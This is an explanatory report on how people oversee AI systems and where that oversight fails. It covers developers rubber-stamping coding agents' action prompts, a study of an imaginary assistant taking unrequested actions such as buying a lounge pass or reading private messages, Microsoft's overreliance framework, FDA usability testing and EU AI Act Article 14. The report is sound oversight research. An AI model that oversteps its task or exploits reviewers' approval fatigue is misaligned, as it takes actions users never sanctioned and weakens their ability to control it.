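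Judging by these answers, developers seem to read the riskiest prompts most carefully, which would be a sensible way to handle hundreds of them. Anthropic's testers did not behave this way. Either people overestimate how carefully they read, or they read a dangerous command and fail to recognise it. A think-aloud test with one planted dangerous command could help to show which is happening. Designers could then show fewer prompts if people aren't reading them, or write clearer ones if people don't understand them.

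The interviews give some reasons for inattention. One developer said that after many similar requests, "I stopped caring." Another complained that having to click something every 10 seconds defeated the purpose of a faster tool. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than a preference. Software that learns from past clicks could therefore learn to allow things the user never considered.

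The study also recommends that prompts show whether an action can be undone, because participants judged deletion less harshly when they had a backup. A developer who refuses a command may object only to that command or to the whole approach, and the agent needs to know which. The participants were volunteers from the researchers' contacts and online communities, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

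Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that those who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily review its actions carefully. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, which is not a reliable difference. Code review may not catch an action such as sending a file to the wrong place, because the action may leave no trace in the finished code.

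Developers who knew about the risks were not more careful when approving actions. Of those who knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. This gives little reason to expect that a warning about dangerous commands would solve the problem, though it doesn't show that awareness makes people careless. Developers who inspected line-by-line changes to the code were less likely to approve several sensitive types of action without close review, perhaps because the changes gave them something concrete to check.

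### Fewer prompts and rules set in advance

An alternative to prompting for every action is to prompt only for those that matter most. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) simulates a reviewer who gets more tired with each request, and finds that asking about every action is less safe than asking about some of them. The paper did not test this finding with people. It does report that people who labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not agreed only moderately (a score of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), which shows why it is hard to choose which actions to ask about. Anthropic avoided this difficulty by planting clearly dangerous commands, so its results may not apply to borderline ones.

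Users could also write their own rules. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) finds that commercial agents often make users choose between frequent prompts and automated review that they have little control over. Rules seem to avoid both problems, because users could decide once, with time to think.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised an imaginary assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and errands. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

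One group approved or refused each action. In another, a model allowed some actions and left the rest for the participant to decide. The last group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

| | Approved every action (34 people) | Model reviewed first (44 people) | Wrote own rules (35 people) |
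|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on permissions, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer than people who had to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap with the model-review group was 14.5 points, but it was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules did not reliably save time either, although they might in longer use, since people write them only once.

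The rules had little effect because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. As a result, 199 of the 245 unrequested actions in this group still led to a prompt, and participants approved 133 of those. Only 15 unrequested actions went ahead automatically under an "allow" rule.

Choosing "ask" was reasonable for spending or deletion, where "never" would also have blocked necessary actions. But every action involving private information was unrequested, so "never" would not have blocked anything necessary there. Participants couldn't know this in advance, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask".

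When a prompt appeared, people who had written rules approved 67% of unrequested actions, while people who were asked about every action approved 40%. Part of this gap may reflect who saw the prompts, because people who had chosen "never" for a category saw no prompts in it. But that can't fully explain the gap, since the rules group also blocked fewer unrequested actions overall. Perhaps writing rules made people feel that they had already protected themselves, but Yan couldn't test this. All three groups felt highly in control, so a satisfaction survey wouldn't have shown the difference.

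In the model-review group, the model referred all seven unrequested actions to the participant. The 53.9% therefore measures people's decisions and isn't comparable with the 89% in Anthropic's study. It suggests that cutting prompts from 18 to 10 doesn't by itself make people more careful, though 18 prompts may be too few to cause much fatigue.

In Yan's study, participants who were asked to approve every action refused about 60% of the unrequested ones, while Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount of money, recipient or data involved. Participants also saw few prompts and weren't coding at the same time. The studies differ in too many ways to show which of these things helped, but the comparison gives reason to doubt that people are bound to miss nearly every action they should refuse.

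Yan's study is limited because it covered one imaginary day with no real consequences, and because Yan recruited some of the rules group later, without random assignment. The result was similar among the people originally assigned at random, although only 16 of them wrote rules.

### Reviewing finished work

With fewer approval prompts, developers depend more on checking what the agent has produced. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of review with 36 people who completed programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes passed the available checks despite a hidden defect.

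Participants easily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only general checks that couldn't have revealed the defect, and others found evidence of it but misread it. In an activity log, these people would have looked like attentive reviewers because they kept checking throughout.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise agents while the agents work, because reviewing only the output doesn't reliably catch errors. The prompt study shows how hard that is when people have to approve one command after another. Plans may be better to review, since they are less frequent and easier to read, and people reject 39% of them. But neither that figure nor the 97% approval rate for commands shows whether people made the right decisions. Researchers could test this by planting a dangerous step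 in an otherwise sensible plan and recording who notices it.

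## Microsoft's procedure for finding and reducing overreliance

Microsoft's *Overreliance risk identification and mitigation framework* (Passi, Vorvoreanu and Kikin-Gil, 2025) describes a procedure that product teams can repeat for each new AI feature, whereas Anthropic's study of approval prompts tested one feature once. A team first works out how likely users are to accept wrong or incomplete output and how much harm that could do. It then changes the interface and tests the changes with users.

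Microsoft divides the work by role. Product managers, engineers and user researchers assess the risk together. Designers, engineers and product managers make the changes, and user researchers test whether they work.

### The research behind it

In 2024 Mihaela Vorvoreanu led user research at Aether, Microsoft's advisory body on AI ethics. In her September talk, *Fostering appropriate reliance on AI* (Vorvoreanu, 2024), she described three problems her team had found in its own studies. Each problem matches one of the framework's design goals.

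| What the team found | Design goal |
|---|---|
| Most people, even advanced users, think of generative AI as ordinary web search | Give users a realistic mental model |
| People are not inclined to check AI output | Signal when to check |
| Many people find checking difficult | Make checking easier |

A *mental model* is a person's understanding of what a system does and how it works. Someone who thinks an assistant looks up its answers has little reason to expect it to invent or omit anything.

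Vorvoreanu also criticised two common design features. People have learned something from the usual notice that AI content may be incorrect, but it doesn't warn them that an answer may be incomplete. Source links resemble the references in a research paper, so they can make an answer seem more rigorous than it is. She gave no sample sizes in the talk, so outsiders can't judge how strong the evidence for the three problems is.

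Vorvoreanu, Passi and colleagues (2025) say in *Fostering appropriate reliance on GenAI* that they derived the goals from barriers seen in multiple studies. The framework takes teams through the process they had used on various Microsoft products. They advise other researchers to test every change with users, because changes meant to reduce overreliance can increase it, as happened in some of the chatbot experiments.

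The team had also reviewed the academic literature twice. The 2022 review covered the causes and consequences of overreliance on AI in general, and promising remedies. The second, *Appropriate reliance on GenAI* (Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, 2024), covered about 50 papers on generative AI. In one of those papers, people found 50% more mistakes in AI summaries when the AI also criticised its own work. Results for highlighting were mixed. In a study where people researched cars, marking words in which the model had low confidence more than doubled accuracy. Marking such words gave programmers no reliable benefit, but marking the code most likely to need editing did help them. Passi and colleagues warn teams against adding every remedy at once, because the extra effort can backfire.

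The framework also draws on Microsoft's Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction, 18 design rules that Saleema Amershi and colleagues published in 2019. The rules are now part of the HAX Toolkit, a set of tools for planning AI products. Guidelines 1 and 2 are to make clear what a system can do and how well it can do it, and guideline 11 is to make clear why the system did what it did.

### Assessing the risk

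Suppose a software company has an assistant that writes one-page summaries of supplier contracts but sometimes omits an important clause. The table shows how the company could carry out the first part of the framework. All figures, including the pass mark, are invented.

| Risk factor | Methods that Microsoft names | What the company does and finds |
|---|---|---|
| AI mistakes: their type, frequency and visibility | Systematic measurement, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system fail), user feedback | Engineers run 200 contracts whose important clauses lawyers have already listed. The assistant omits one in 12 contracts (6%). No user has complained. |
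| Impact of accepting a mistake | Impact assessment | A customer who misses a renewal clause could have to pay for an unwanted second year. |
| User characteristics | Existing research, surveys | Most users are purchasing managers who rarely read contracts and trust the assistant. |

Users who never see a clause have nothing to complain about until the bill arrives, so the lack of complaints is not reassuring. The 6% is also hard to interpret by itself. Microsoft points out that frequent mistakes reach more users, but rare ones may be harder to notice.

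Microsoft associates overreliance with low AI literacy, little expertise in the subject, unfamiliarity with the task and high overall trust in AI. The purchasing managers have most of these traits. Microsoft also suggests imagining the headline that would follow a failure, which here might be "Firm pays for unwanted year after AI skips renewal clause". The company records the risk as high.

### Working towards the three goals

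For each goal, Microsoft lists possible interface changes, questions for researchers and ways to answer them. *Heuristic evaluation*, in the first row, is a form of expert review.

| Goal | Possible changes | What researchers need to find out | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic mental model | First-use screens, disclaimers, tooltips, messages while the user waits, expressions of uncertainty | Do users know that AI is involved, what it can do and how it fails? Do they know that it generates text and doesn't merely retrieve it? | Usability testing, heuristic evaluation, other user research |
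| Signals of when to check | Highlighted words, expressions of doubt, pauses, confirmation boxes, critiques or questions from the AI | Do users understand that they need to review the output? Does the interface get them to do so before they use it? | Cognitive walkthrough, usability testing |
| Easier checking | Sources, explanations | Can users find these aids? Are the aids reliable? Do they help, including for people with accessibility needs? | Usability testing that measures accuracy, time and satisfaction |

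To give users a realistic mental model, the contract company adds a first-use message explaining that a summary may leave out important clauses and that this happened in 6% of test contracts. Specialists check that the message follows the HAX guidelines and is easy to find again. In a usability test, researchers then ask participants what could be wrong with a summary. A participant who mentions only a wrong date hasn't understood that the main risk is a missing clause.

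To show users when to check the contract, designers add a list of ten common clause types. If the assistant finds nothing about renewal, the list shows "Renewal: none". During a cognitive walkthrough, reviewers realise that a purchasing manager would probably read this as meaning that the contract doesn't renew. The designers change it to "Renewal: nothing found, check the contract". Users can now see where the assistant may have missed a clause, but only for the ten listed types, and they may wrongly assume that the contract contains no other important clauses.

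To make checking easier, each line of the summary links to the clause it describes. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, an internal assistant that answers more than 1,000 licensing questions a week also links its answers to specific clauses in the product terms. A clause missing from the summary has no link, so the contract company also adds a button that searches the contract for renewal wording. Researchers watch people use it, including people who rely on screen readers.

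### Setting a pass mark

Microsoft gives no pass mark, so the company has to choose one. Suppose it decides that users should end up unaware of an important clause in no more than 1% of contracts. The assistant omits a clause in 6%. If *m* is the share of omissions that users fail to notice, the company needs

0.06 × *m* ≤ 0.01,

so *m* can be at most about 0.167, or one omission in six.

The researchers recruit 120 purchasing managers and give half the redesigned version and half the plain summary. Each person gets four contracts with their summaries, decides whether to sign each contract or send it to a lawyer, and gives reasons. Three summaries are complete, and one has a seeded error: it omits a clause that should send the contract to a lawyer. The seeded errors are the 12 omissions that the engineers found, so they are realistic and include some that the new list doesn't cover. Five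 people in each group see each omission, at a random point in the session. Afterwards, the researchers tell participants about the seeded error.

A participant who mentions the missing clause has caught the omission. The researchers also record how often people wrongly report that a complete summary lacks something, how long they take, which links they open and how satisfied they are.

The company decides beforehand that a version passes if no more than 5 of its 60 users miss the omission. This is stricter than one in six, which would be 10 out of 60, because a poor design could do well by luck. If users really missed one omission in six, the chance of five or fewer misses would be

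Σ C(60, *k*) (1/6)ᵏ (5/6)⁶⁰⁻ᵏ for *k* = 0 to 5, or about 0.05.

The calculation treats the 60 results as independent, which is only roughly true when five people see the same omission. The strict test would also reject some acceptable designs. A design whose users miss 5% of omissions would pass about 92% of the time, but one whose users miss 10%, which the company would also accept, would pass only about 44% of the time. With a larger sample, fewer acceptable designs would fail.

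The company also fixes its response to each result before the test.

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| Redesigned version passes, with no more than 18 false reports on its 180 complete summaries | Release it |
| Redesigned version passes, with more than 18 false reports | Release it to a small group while designers reduce unnecessary checking |
| Only the plain summary passes | Remove the additions, which seem to have backfired |
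| Neither passes, and 6 to 15 users of the redesigned version miss the omission | Hold the release, revise the design and test it on new people |
| Neither passes, and 16 or more miss it | Hold the release until engineers reduce the number of omissions |

The reason for the last decision is that a better model allows a looser pass mark. If the assistant omitted a clause in only 2% of contracts, users could miss half the omissions and the company would still meet its 1% target. But people may check less when errors are rarer, so the researchers would have to test the new version too.

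The test might make the product look safer than it is. One summary in four contains an omission, compared with about one in 17 in normal use, and people who know they are in a study may read more carefully. The company could allow for this by lowering the pass mark or by giving each person more contracts with complete summaries.

### From findings to release decisions

A pass mark matters only if someone has the authority to stop a release. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard sets the company's rules for releasing AI products. The 2022 version divided broad principles into goals, turned the goals into requirements and matched the requirements to tools (Microsoft, 2022). For example, it required teams to complete an impact assessment early in development and have it reviewed. A team could use the same assessment for the second risk factor in the overreliance framework.

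Microsoft has since rebuilt the Standard. The 2026 version has core requirements for all AI models, platforms and applications, and additional requirements for particular cases, such as AI agents and emotionally sensitive conversations. It also has a new chapter for teams that deploy other companies' AI applications. Microsoft says these deployments involve designing the experience so that users interpret output correctly, with safeguards to discourage inappropriate reliance.

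From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release, and more than 450 uses it considered sensitive. It doesn't report how many of these reviews delayed or stopped a release, or how many included a test of whether users caught errors.

The Microsoft report describes two cases in which evidence affected a release. In one, the team did user research with people from different socio-economic backgrounds before launching Copilot Health, which answers personal health questions. It first released the product to selected US adults, to match the group it had studied. This sensibly avoids applying findings to people who weren't in the research, but the report doesn't say whether participants caught wrong answers.

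The second case is a customer-service agent on Microsoft's websites. Its team runs automated tests for safety and for whether answers match their sources, and halts deployment if the results fall below a set standard. This standard applies to what the AI writes, as do most of the launch tests that OpenAI added after its April 2025 update. The contract company's pass mark instead covers how users act on the AI's output.

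Microsoft bases its process on the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The framework's four functions fit the contract example fairly well. The company *maps* the risk by identifying the omissions and the harm they could cause, *measures* it with the seeded-error test, and *manages* it by redesigning the interface or holding the release. It must also *govern* the risk by deciding who can order that hold.

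NIST is also developing ways to test AI with users, in a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). The *ARIA Program Companion Document* describes three kinds of test. Model testing checks whether a system can do what its developer claims. In red teaming, testers try to make the system cause harm. Field testing examines the good and bad effects of regular use.

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports on a pilot of all three. The researchers had people label the recorded conversations and gave the testers questionnaires, then combined the results. The labels could show that a tester accepted a false statement during the conversation, but neither the labels nor the questionnaires directly record what the tester would do afterwards. In September 2026, NIST published a manual for planning evaluations of this kind.

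GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* quotes an argument for combining several kinds of evidence because a single number is often not enough to describe performance. This is a fair objection to the contract company's pass mark, since a version could pass even if the five people who missed the omission were the only users who saw the same disastrous clause. The company still needs a clear release rule, but it should check who missed what before applying it.

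### What the framework leaves open

Microsoft limits the framework to output based on a reliable source, such as a specialist database or web search results. It covers a contract summary, because anyone can compare that with the contract, but not advice on whether to leave a job or the open-ended personal conversations in which sycophancy does harm. Microsoft covers some of these conversations in a separate policy on sensitive interactions, which sets limits meant to stop users from becoming emotionally entangled with AI.

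Even for output within its scope, the framework leaves much to each team's judgement. Researchers have to decide whether a message or a source link is "effective", but Microsoft doesn't define the word. One team might be satisfied if 80% of users understand a warning, while another might insist that users catch 80% of errors. Microsoft could require every team to set its own number before testing and explain the choice. A single number for all products would be no better than leaving the word undefined, because a missed clause in a contract and a missed item in meeting notes do very different amounts of harm.

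The framework also doesn't tell teams to include wrong output in their usability tests. A team could measure accuracy, time and satisfaction, as Microsoft recommends, using only summaries that happened to be complete. The results would look excellent, but the team wouldn't learn whether users rely too much on the AI.

Microsoft's researchers have also proposed two standards for appropriate reliance. In the framework, accepting a wrong or incomplete answer always counts as overreliance. Passi and colleagues had earlier preferred a standard based on expected accuracy, under which people rely appropriately if they follow an AI that is likely to do better than they would. In an example they borrow, a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure of the answer, it is sensible to follow the AI, even when it turns out to be wrong.

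The choice could change the contract company's decision. Suppose purchasing managers who read without AI miss an important clause in 20% of contracts. Managers who trusted the plain summary completely would miss one in only 6%. The summary would fail the company's test but still be much safer than what people do now. Like Schemmer and colleagues, Passi and colleagues suggest comparing people with and without the AI, so the company could add a third group that gets no summary. If that group did much worse, the company would have a good case for releasing the product while improving it, though a weaker one if a lawyer would otherwise read the contracts.

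None of these comparisons would detect a gradual loss of skill, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (2025) also lists as a risk of overreliance.

There is little evidence about how product teams use such guidance. When the HAX guidelines were new, 49 design practitioners tried applying them to 20 popular AI products. This was a good test of whether designers could understand the guidelines and spot violations, but it didn't measure whether the guidelines led to better products.

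Microsoft says its product groups have their own responsible-AI specialists, and that employees answer a few factual questions about a product to find out which requirements apply. It also reports that 99% of employees have completed conduct training that covers responsible AI. This shows that employees have access to the guidance, but not that they follow it. The 2026 report doesn't mention the overreliance framework by name or describe any case where a test of users' reliance stopped a release.

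Independent researchers also appear not to have studied teams using the framework. They could do so by giving the framework to some teams and not others, planting the same errors in the finished products, and comparing how many users catch them. Microsoft could provide useful evidence sooner by publishing how many of its yearly reviews included a seeded-error test and what the teams did when users failed it, even if it left out product names.

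## Legal rules on testing with users

Microsoft can choose whether its teams test for overreliance, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may expect medical device companies to run a study with representative users before it lets a device onto the US market. The European Union's AI Act will require companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, but it doesn't prescribe a test of whether people actually do so.

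Neither set of rules applies to most general-purpose chatbots. The chatbots in the Oxford trial gave medical advice, but their makers didn't sell them as medical devices.

### How US device makers test with users

The FDA describes its process in *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016). *Human factors engineering* means designing a device around what its users can and can't do reliably. According to Research Collective, a human factors consultancy, the FDA's August 2026 revision updated definitions and moved advice on documentation elsewhere, but left the process largely unchanged. The guidance isn't binding, so a manufacturer may use another method that satisfies the law, but the underlying regulation requires makers of certain devices to validate their designs.

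Suppose a company develops an AI app that recommends insulin doses. It first describes the users and where they will use the app. One user might be a patient who wakes at three in the morning, shaky from low blood sugar. Diabetes can damage eyesight and the nerves in the hands, so the company should include people with those problems in its tests.

Next, the company lists the mistakes users could make and the harm each could cause. The FDA puts more weight on severity than on probability, because it is very hard to predict how often people will make a mistake. A *critical task* is one that could cause serious harm if the user does it wrongly or not at all. Entering a blood sugar reading is a critical task here, since a misplaced decimal point could lead to a dangerous overdose.

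The company then tries to remove the hazards. The FDA prefers changes to the design itself, such as having the app read the glucose meter directly. Protective measures, such as an alert for an unusually large dose, come second. Instructions and training come last because users have to remember them. The company runs its formative tests during this stage.

The final step is *human factors validation*, the FDA's form of summative testing. Representative users perform every critical task with the finished design under realistic conditions. The company defines success for each task beforehand, and its own employees can't normally take part. Participants get only the training that real users would get, then wait before the test so they have time to forget some of it.

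The FDA doesn't accept thinking aloud in a validation test, because people don't normally do it when using a device. Kim and colleagues' results support this rule, since people opened source links far more often in think-aloud sessions than in the later online experiment. Researchers instead watch silently and interview participants afterwards about every error and every *close call*, a dangerous mistake from which the participant recovers in time.

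The company has to find the cause of each failure that could lead to serious harm. In one of the FDA's invented examples, three participants start flushing an infusion line while it is still connected to the patient. In interviews, they say the on-screen options confused them, and two participants who made no error mention the same confusion. The manufacturer redesigns the screen, and nobody makes the mistake in a new test. It could not just promise a clearer manual, because the FDA wants test data showing that such a change works.

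In another example of remaining errors, participants read a warning to disinfect their skin before a blood test but skip the step because "that's just not how I do it." The FDA would accept this risk because a redesign probably wouldn't change the habit and the test's benefits outweigh the risk of infection.

IEC 62366-1, the international standard on usability engineering for medical devices, describes much the same process. The FDA recognises the standard and drew on it for the new definitions in its August revision.

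### Why 15 participants can be enough

The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct user group. If adults, teenagers and nurses will all use the insulin app, the company needs at least 45. The minimum can be higher for some types of device.

Suppose all 15 people in one group complete a critical task safely. The true failure rate could still be fairly high. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the rate *p* at which 15 successes in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

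(1 − *p*)¹⁵ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 0.18.

So even if no participant fails, about 18% of users could still operate the device dangerously. The company would need 59 participants with no failures to rule out a rate above 5%, and 299 to rule out a rate above 1%.

The FDA accepts this because the test is meant to find the parts of the interface that cause errors so that the manufacturer can fix them, not to estimate a failure rate or compare one with a pass mark. A single failure can reveal a badly placed button, and the manufacturer has to investigate that failure whether the true rate is 2% or 20%.

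The number 15 comes largely from a 2003 experiment by Laura Faulkner, in which 60 people used the same software. She drew repeated samples from them and counted how many of the known problems each sample revealed.

| People in the sample | Average share of problems found | Worst sample |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86% | 55% |
| 10 | 95% | 82% |
| 15 | 97% | 90% |
| 20 | 98% | 95% |
| 30 | 99% | 97% |

Testing 30 people instead of 15 revealed only two percentage points more of the known problems on average. But the known problems were ones that these 60 people had run into, so the percentages are a poor guide to how many rarer problems a test would find. A test with 15 people has only a 54% chance of revealing a problem that affects one user in 20. The FDA acknowledges that subtle problems require more participants and that no formula gives the correct number of participants for every device.

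This reasoning works better for a confusing button than for overreliance. If patients accept a wrong dose because the previous 200 were right, there may be no single part of the screen to fix. A redesign might only make the error less common. If nine of 15 people accepted the wrong dose before the redesign and five of 15 afterwards, the difference could easily be due to chance. A company that wants to know whether a change reduces overreliance needs a larger experiment with a comparison group.

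It is also unclear whether accepting a wrong AI answer counts as a user's mistake. The 2016 guidance defines a *use error* as a user's action or failure to act that differs from what the manufacturer expected and could cause harm, excluding results caused solely by a device failure. If the insulin app recommends ten times the right dose and the patient takes it, the company could call this a failure of the app. But if the company's safety case assumes that patients will notice absurd doses, then failing to notice one is a use error, and noticing it is a critical task. The company should therefore include absurd doses in its validation test, because otherwise it has no evidence that patients will notice them.

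### When the FDA wants to see the study

A manufacturer that runs a validation test does not always have to send the results to the FDA. On 29 May 2026, the agency published final guidance on what to submit, and it took effect on 1 August. FDA staff explain the guidance's three categories in *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a public briefing.

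| Category | When it applies | What to submit | FDA example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A change doesn't affect the interface, users, uses, settings, training or labelling | A conclusion and short summary | A better algorithm for detecting lesions in the gut, with the same screens |
| 2 | No critical task is new or affected, or the manufacturer can justify not submitting a new test | A written rationale | A new single-use blood lancet that resembles existing ones |
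| 3 | Critical tasks are new or affected, and the device's complexity, history or safeguards call for a new test | A full report, including the validation test | A touchscreen that replaces the old controls on an infusion pump |

A manufacturer of a new device can also use category 1 if the interface is similar to that of a device it already sells. The categories determine only what is submitted. The manufacturer still has to decide under its own procedures when to run a validation test, and it should keep the records.

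The first example is the most doubtful for AI, because a better algorithm can change how doctors behave even if the screens stay the same. Suppose the old version misses 10% of lesions and doctors find half of those themselves, leaving 5% undetected. The new version misses only 6%, but doctors have come to trust it and find just one in ten of the lesions it misses, so 5.4% go undetected and patients are slightly worse off. A summary stating that the interface hasn't changed would not reveal this.

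The FDA reviews an algorithm's performance separately, and its reviewers can ask for more information. But they learn about this problem only if someone has tested doctors and the new algorithm together.

### Guidance for AI devices

The FDA's 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, recommends evaluating the performance of the "human-AI team" when a person interprets the device's output. For software that helps doctors read medical images, the main evidence is usually a *reader study*, which compares doctors' performance with and without the tool.

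The FDA also asks for a full description of the interface, including what users see and when. The labelling should state that the device uses AI, what the output means, how well the device performs for different groups of patients, and what its known limitations are. The FDA warns that explanations and visualisations could significantly mislead users unless the manufacturer tests them with the intended users.

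An appendix on usability covers devices with no critical task, which may therefore not need a validation report. The FDA points out that users may be unable to check an AI recommendation for themselves, especially if they have little training or must act urgently. It suggests testing whether they can find and apply the relevant information. For a complex device, the manufacturer could run a small clinical study that records how users interpreted each output and what they did next.

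This is close to a test of reliance but, like Microsoft's framework, the appendix doesn't ask for wrong outputs to be included.

The guidance appears to still be a draft as of December 2026. The FDA put the final version on its lower-priority list for the 2026 fiscal year, and Henry and Forton (2026) still described it as a draft in February. In October, the agency named AI guidance among its fiscal 2027 priorities, as Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. Manufacturers can use the draft to see what reviewers may ask, but it isn't settled policy yet.

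### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested how doctors respond to wrong output in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast X-rays on the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that were presented as coming from an AI system, but the researchers had set them. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

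| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The study can't show how much of this was automation bias, because everyone saw a suggestion for every image and some would have made mistakes without one. The sample was small, and a real product would probably make different and less frequent errors.

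The results also show that overall accuracy in a reader study could hide how badly some readers do when the AI is wrong. If a real tool were right 95% of the time and the radiologists behaved as they did here, the inexperienced group would rate about 77% of images correctly and the very experienced group about 80%. The groups would look nearly equal, although the very experienced group was more than twice as likely to be right when the AI was wrong. Manufacturers should therefore report readers' accuracy separately for cases the AI got right and cases it got wrong.

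### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, sets strict rules for *high-risk* systems. These include certain systems used in employment, education, migration and access to essential services, as well as AI in some regulated products. Article 14 requires the *provider*, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

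Suppose an employer uses an AI system to rank 300 job applicants, and a recruiter oversees it. The table lists what the system must let the recruiter do under Article 14, with a possible test of each ability. The Act does not require these tests.

| What the overseer must be able to do | Possible test with recruiters |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect malfunctions | Make the system ignore one page of every CV and record who notices |
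| Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output | Compare how often recruiters accept good and bad rankings |
| Interpret the output correctly | Ask what a score of 80 means and which applicants to interview |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Rank a clearly qualified applicant last and record whether the recruiter moves them up |
| Intervene or stop the system safely | Start sending wrong rejection letters and time how long recruiters take to stop them |

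The second requirement names automation bias, which is unusual in a law. But it concerns only awareness, which didn't make the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey more careful. A provider might try to meet it with a notice telling recruiters not to rely too much on the rankings, but the notice might not change what recruiters do.

The power to stop a system has a similar weakness, because it helps only if the overseer realises that something is wrong. Most of Anthropic's testers had that power and still approved the dangerous command.

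Article 14 has a more specific rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by matching faces from a camera. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The second person may catch an error the first missed, but if both trust the system, they may make the same mistake.

### What counts as proof

The Act sets no number of participants and no maximum rate of missed errors. Providers must test high-risk systems against metrics they set in advance, and their technical documentation must include an assessment of the oversight measures. A provider could settle for testing the system's accuracy and describing the override button. A seeded-error test with recruiters would be much better evidence, but the Act doesn't clearly require one.

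For most stand-alone high-risk systems, the provider also checks its own compliance. No outside reviewer examines the evidence before the system reaches the market, whereas the FDA does so for a Class III medical device. National authorities can ask for the documentation later.

Technical standards could settle some of these questions. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, have been drafting prEN 18229-1, which covers record-keeping, transparency and human oversight. Once the EU formally adopts a standard for this purpose, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers. Many providers will only describe the controls unless the final standard also requires results from representative users, which would give them a strong reason to recruit some.

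Providers don't have to comply with the EU AI Act's high-risk rules yet. The rules were due to apply from August 2026 to stand-alone systems and from August 2027 to those in regulated products, but the EU postponed them by amending the Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amendments were in force by 29 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those in products.

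Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the delay was partly meant to give companies access to standards and guidelines before the rules apply. This is reasonable, since a company that designs a test now may find that the standard requires a different one. But Article 14 won't protect a job applicant whom a recruiter wrongly rejects on an AI's advice in early 2027.

### Should the law require user tests?

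*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) argues that requiring human oversight can do harm when nobody has shown that the oversight works. Green surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. The requirement can then make a faulty system seem acceptable and shift blame to the person who failed to correct it. Green proposes requiring government agencies to provide evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

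The radiology results support his concern. A hospital could truthfully say that a doctor reviews every AI suggestion, even if the doctor corrects fewer than half of the wrong ones. The concern is weaker where oversight serves other purposes, such as giving a rejected applicant someone to appeal to, which can be worthwhile even if the recruiter misses many errors.

The opposing argument is that detailed rules would come too early or cost too much. It has come up in the United States, where the FDA (2026) asked in August for views on how to regulate devices that use generative AI. More than 500 responses offered competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports judging devices by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be. It warns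 that rules that are too strict or too lax could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment, so it isn't simply asking for fewer rules.

To rule out a miss rate above 5%, a manufacturer would need to test 59 radiologists, whose time is expensive, and all of them would have to catch the planted error. A company that changes its model every two months might have to repeat the test six times a year. A fixed test could also become outdated, or encourage companies to design products that catch only the errors in the test.

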